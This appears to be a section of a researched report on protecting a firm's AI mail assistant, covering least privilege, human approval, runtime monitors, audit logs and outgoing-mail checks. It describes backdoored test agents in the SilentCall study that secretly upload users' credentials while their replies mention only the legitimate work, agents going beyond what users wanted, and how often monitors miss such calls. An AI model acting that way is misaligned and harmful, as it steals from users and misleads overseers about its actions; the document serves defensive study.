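
Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The agencies' example of too much access is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege for agents into five levels, which the firm could apply like this:

| Level | Possible limit for the mail assistant |
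|---|---|
| Which tools the model can see | It can look up orders and draft replies, but not browse the web |
| Whether a step needs the tool | It looks up an order only when a customer asks about one |
| What the model puts into the tool | It can address a reply only to the customer who wrote |
| What data comes back | It sees the delivery date but not the card number |
| What it can delegate | A translation program gets the text but no access to the mailbox |

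The assistant also doesn't need any passwords. A separate program can hold the mail server's password and send the finished letters, so the model has no password to leak. When an agent does need a credential, the agencies recommend one that expires when the job is done. They also recommend that a person approve connections to outside networks.

These limits protect the firm's secrets better than its customers'. To get a customer's password with a phishing letter, the assistant needs only permission to write to customers, which it can't work without. Strict limits can also block legitimate work, so *Authorization Architectures* recommends counting wrongful refusals and delays as well as prevented attacks.

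### Asking a person first

An agent can also wait for a person's approval before it does anything consequential. OpenAI often designs its agents to ask before they send an email or complete a purchase. The six agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

However, people who approve many requests soon stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading them. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of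 the same commands. Testers refused the command about 17 per cent of the time early in a session and about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic makes the automated check. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own systems. The decline during a session is still a good reason to ask for approval rarely. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay attention when a request needs thought. The firm should probably require staff approval only for letters that ask a customer for something sensitive.

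### A harmful action that benchmarks missed

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) tested several ways to catch an agent with a backdoor. The researchers built six test models, each with four or eight billion parameters, that worked as programming agents. An agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured commands to other software. When the trigger was present, the models made an extra call that would upload the user's credentials to an outside address.

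They did this on at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, usually alongside the work the user had asked for, but their replies described only the legitimate work. An unaltered model that was shown the same call and its result mentioned the upload in more than 90 per cent of its replies. An agent's description of what it did is therefore poor evidence when the developer may be malicious.

Eighteen standard benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning, programming, tool use and safety, did not reveal the backdoor, which is unsurprising because the trigger was absent. The researchers had also trained a clean model of each size, using the same method but without the malicious examples. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the larger clean model scored 55.3 per cent and its simplest backdoored counterpart scored 55.6. That backdoored model scored 7.7 points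 lower on a test of social bias, but with only one clean model of each size, the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

Three other methods did detect the backdoor:

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | The agent's tool calls | Caught every harmful call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| High-temperature sampling | The weights and a way to recognise a harmful call | Harmful call appeared on 2–4% of prompts without the trigger, and never from a clean twin |
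| Comparison with a clean twin | The original model and the training recipe | Weights had shifted 1.46 to 2.20 times as far as the twin's |

Anyone who runs an agent can use the monitor. The comparison is realistic mainly for model hosts and safety teams.

### Checking each action before it happens

A backdoor of this kind can do harm only by making a tool call, and a runtime monitor examines each call before the agent's software carries it out.

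The monitor in *SilentCall* has two stages. A small classifier first rates the call in isolation as safe, warning or critical, in about four milliseconds. If the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. For example, a command to delete a folder looks alarming by itself but is fine if the user asked for it.

The researchers tested the monitor on 3,181 malicious calls and 6,826 legitimate ones. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35 per cent of the legitimate ones. Adding the second stage reduced the false-positive rate to 1.73 per cent, or about 118 calls, and the monitor still caught every malicious call. The monitor added an average of 520 milliseconds per call. The delay would probably be shorter in normal use, because nearly a third of the test calls were malicious and all of those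 went to the slower second stage. If only the classifier's false alarms went there, the average would be about 200 milliseconds.

The 100 per cent detection rate is much less impressive than it looks, because every malicious call carried the same harmful command, which Pallakonda and colleagues had placed in 3,181 conversations. The result is therefore closer to one success than to 3,181. They acknowledge this and give no margin of error for the detection rate. The classifier's training data didn't include the command, which is still encouraging. The false-positive rate is better evidence, since the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would set off about 17 false alarms.

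Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides better evidence about varied calls. It describes a similar two-stage monitor, which in tests wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff. The monitor missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, the test most like *SilentCall*. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only nine misses, the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The monitor doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a call approved.

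A monitor that misses one attempt in 20 can still be very useful against a backdoor. When it blocks a call, the firm gets an example of the hidden behaviour and the conversation that triggered it, which auditors had been unable to find. The firm could then stop using the model before the next attempt.

### Two checks before deployment

High-temperature sampling changes how a language model draws its tokens. If the model gives token *i* a score $z_i$, the probability of choosing it is

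$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. With two possible tokens that score 5 and 0, the model would choose the weaker one 0.7 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 7.6 per cent at a temperature of 2.

At a temperature of 2, the backdoored models sometimes made the harmful call even without the trigger, while their clean twins never made it in 12,000 trials. If the call appears on 2 per cent of prompts, an auditor needs about 150 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, whereas random testing at ordinary settings could take millions of prompts.

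But the auditor has to recognise the call. The researchers searched for the exact command they had planted, which an auditor wouldn't know. They suggest using their classifier instead but haven't tested this on other payloads. False alarms could be a serious problem, because even the full monitor's false-positive rate of 1.73 per cent is almost as high as the rate at which some of the models made the harmful call.

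The comparison with a clean twin measures how much the distribution of a model's weights has changed since fine-tuning began. The backdoored models had changed more than their twins, even after the same number of training steps. But two clean models might also differ from each other, and the researchers had only one clean model of each size. Unlike most weight scanners, the method also requires the suspect model's training recipe, and a malicious developer could lie about that.

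### Records the agent doesn't write

If something harmful gets through, the firm needs to know which customers it reached. The assistant's own account isn't reliable, and the log may not be either, because it usually comes from the harness, the program that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness.

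Sealing the log with a hash shows only that nobody changed it afterwards, not that it was accurate to begin with. The researchers made one harness write false records in 28 runs, and its seal passed verification every time. Records can also be wrong without any malice. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

Careful reading doesn't help much. One language model flagged 49 per cent of the records that researchers had altered and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the genuine ones. Panels of three people flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the genuine ones.

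Keeping a second record outside the harness worked far better. The researchers logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the programs the agent ran, then compared this log with the harness's own. In the strictest test, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. The firm could similarly compare the assistant's record with the mail server's list of sent messages. The six agencies likewise recommend checking agents' reports against system logs that the agents can't alter.

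The logs also have to contain the right information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which existing agent logs rarely included approvals and never included times. Better records needn't slow an agent noticeably. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking actions in advance and keeping records that reveal tampering added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

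### What the firm can check in an outgoing letter

Recipients are the easiest thing to check. *Environment Steering* (2026) gives the example of a rule that mail can go only to the person named in the original task. Ordinary software can enforce this rule by comparing two addresses, without judging anyone's intentions.

The firm should apply the rule where mail leaves its systems, as well as to the assistant's tool call. The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) describes a mail tool for AI assistants, downloaded 1,643 times, that secretly sent its developer a blind copy of every message. The malicious line was in the tool's code, so even a model with no hidden malicious behavior would have leaked mail through it. The tool call would have listed only the intended recipient, but a check at the mail server could have caught the extra one.

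The firm can also allow links only to its own website and those of a few partners. It should check the whole address, because a link can carry private data as well as a destination, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. It is probably safest to let the assistant choose from a list of complete links that staff have approved.

Requests for credentials are harder to check, but a policy against them would help. If the firm never asks for passwords or card numbers by email, any letter that asks for them is wrong, whether the cause is a backdoor or a mistake. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 letters a day and 2 per cent of them mention passwords or card numbers. A member of staff could read those 20 before they go out.

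Text is harder to judge than a tool call. A tool call has labelled fields, and the address in one of them either matches the customer's or doesn't. A letter can ask for a password in many different ways, and a letter warning customers never to share their password uses many of the same words.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied a similar problem, phishing sent from employees' hijacked accounts, using 113 million emails from 92 organisations. In testing, their detector found 87.3 per cent of the known attacks and raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails, but only 23 per cent of its alerts were for real attacks because attacks were rare.

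The detector gave the most weight to how obscure an email's links were (0.42 out of 1), followed by the number of recipients (0.34), how unusual the group of recipients was (0.17), and suspicious wording (0.06). This supports checking links and recipients first, although the detector judged wording only by a list of about 150 words and phrases. The detector would also be less useful for a mail assistant that writes to one customer at a time, since most of the attackers had written to many people at once.

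Modern language models are much better at interpreting text than a list of phrases is, but they also write better phishing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that the wording of AI-written phishing is closer to that of legitimate mail than the wording of older phishing is. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of legitimate emails in English and 17.1 per cent in Chinese. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, so the model's 89 per cent detection rate in English is a very rough estimate. Current models would probably do better.

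Context reduces the false alarms. Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026), in *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, gave language models a user's earlier legitimate emails and information about the reputation of domains and links. For one model, this cut false alarms by two thirds. The firm could similarly give a checker the customer's question and the firm's policies, so that the checker only has to decide whether the reply asks for something it shouldn't.

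None of these checks would reliably catch bad advice in an otherwise ordinary letter. The insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote poses the same difficulty, because someone has to understand the content to notice the harm.

### When the operator wants the hidden skill

All of these measures work only if whoever runs the model wants to prevent harm. A criminal who uses a model to write phishing emails controls its permissions, monitor and logs, and can switch the protections off. His targets have to rely on their own mail filters and caution.

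Runtime checks also do little to justify publishing a model that might have a dangerous hidden skill, because the developer can't make anyone who downloads the weights keep the checks running.
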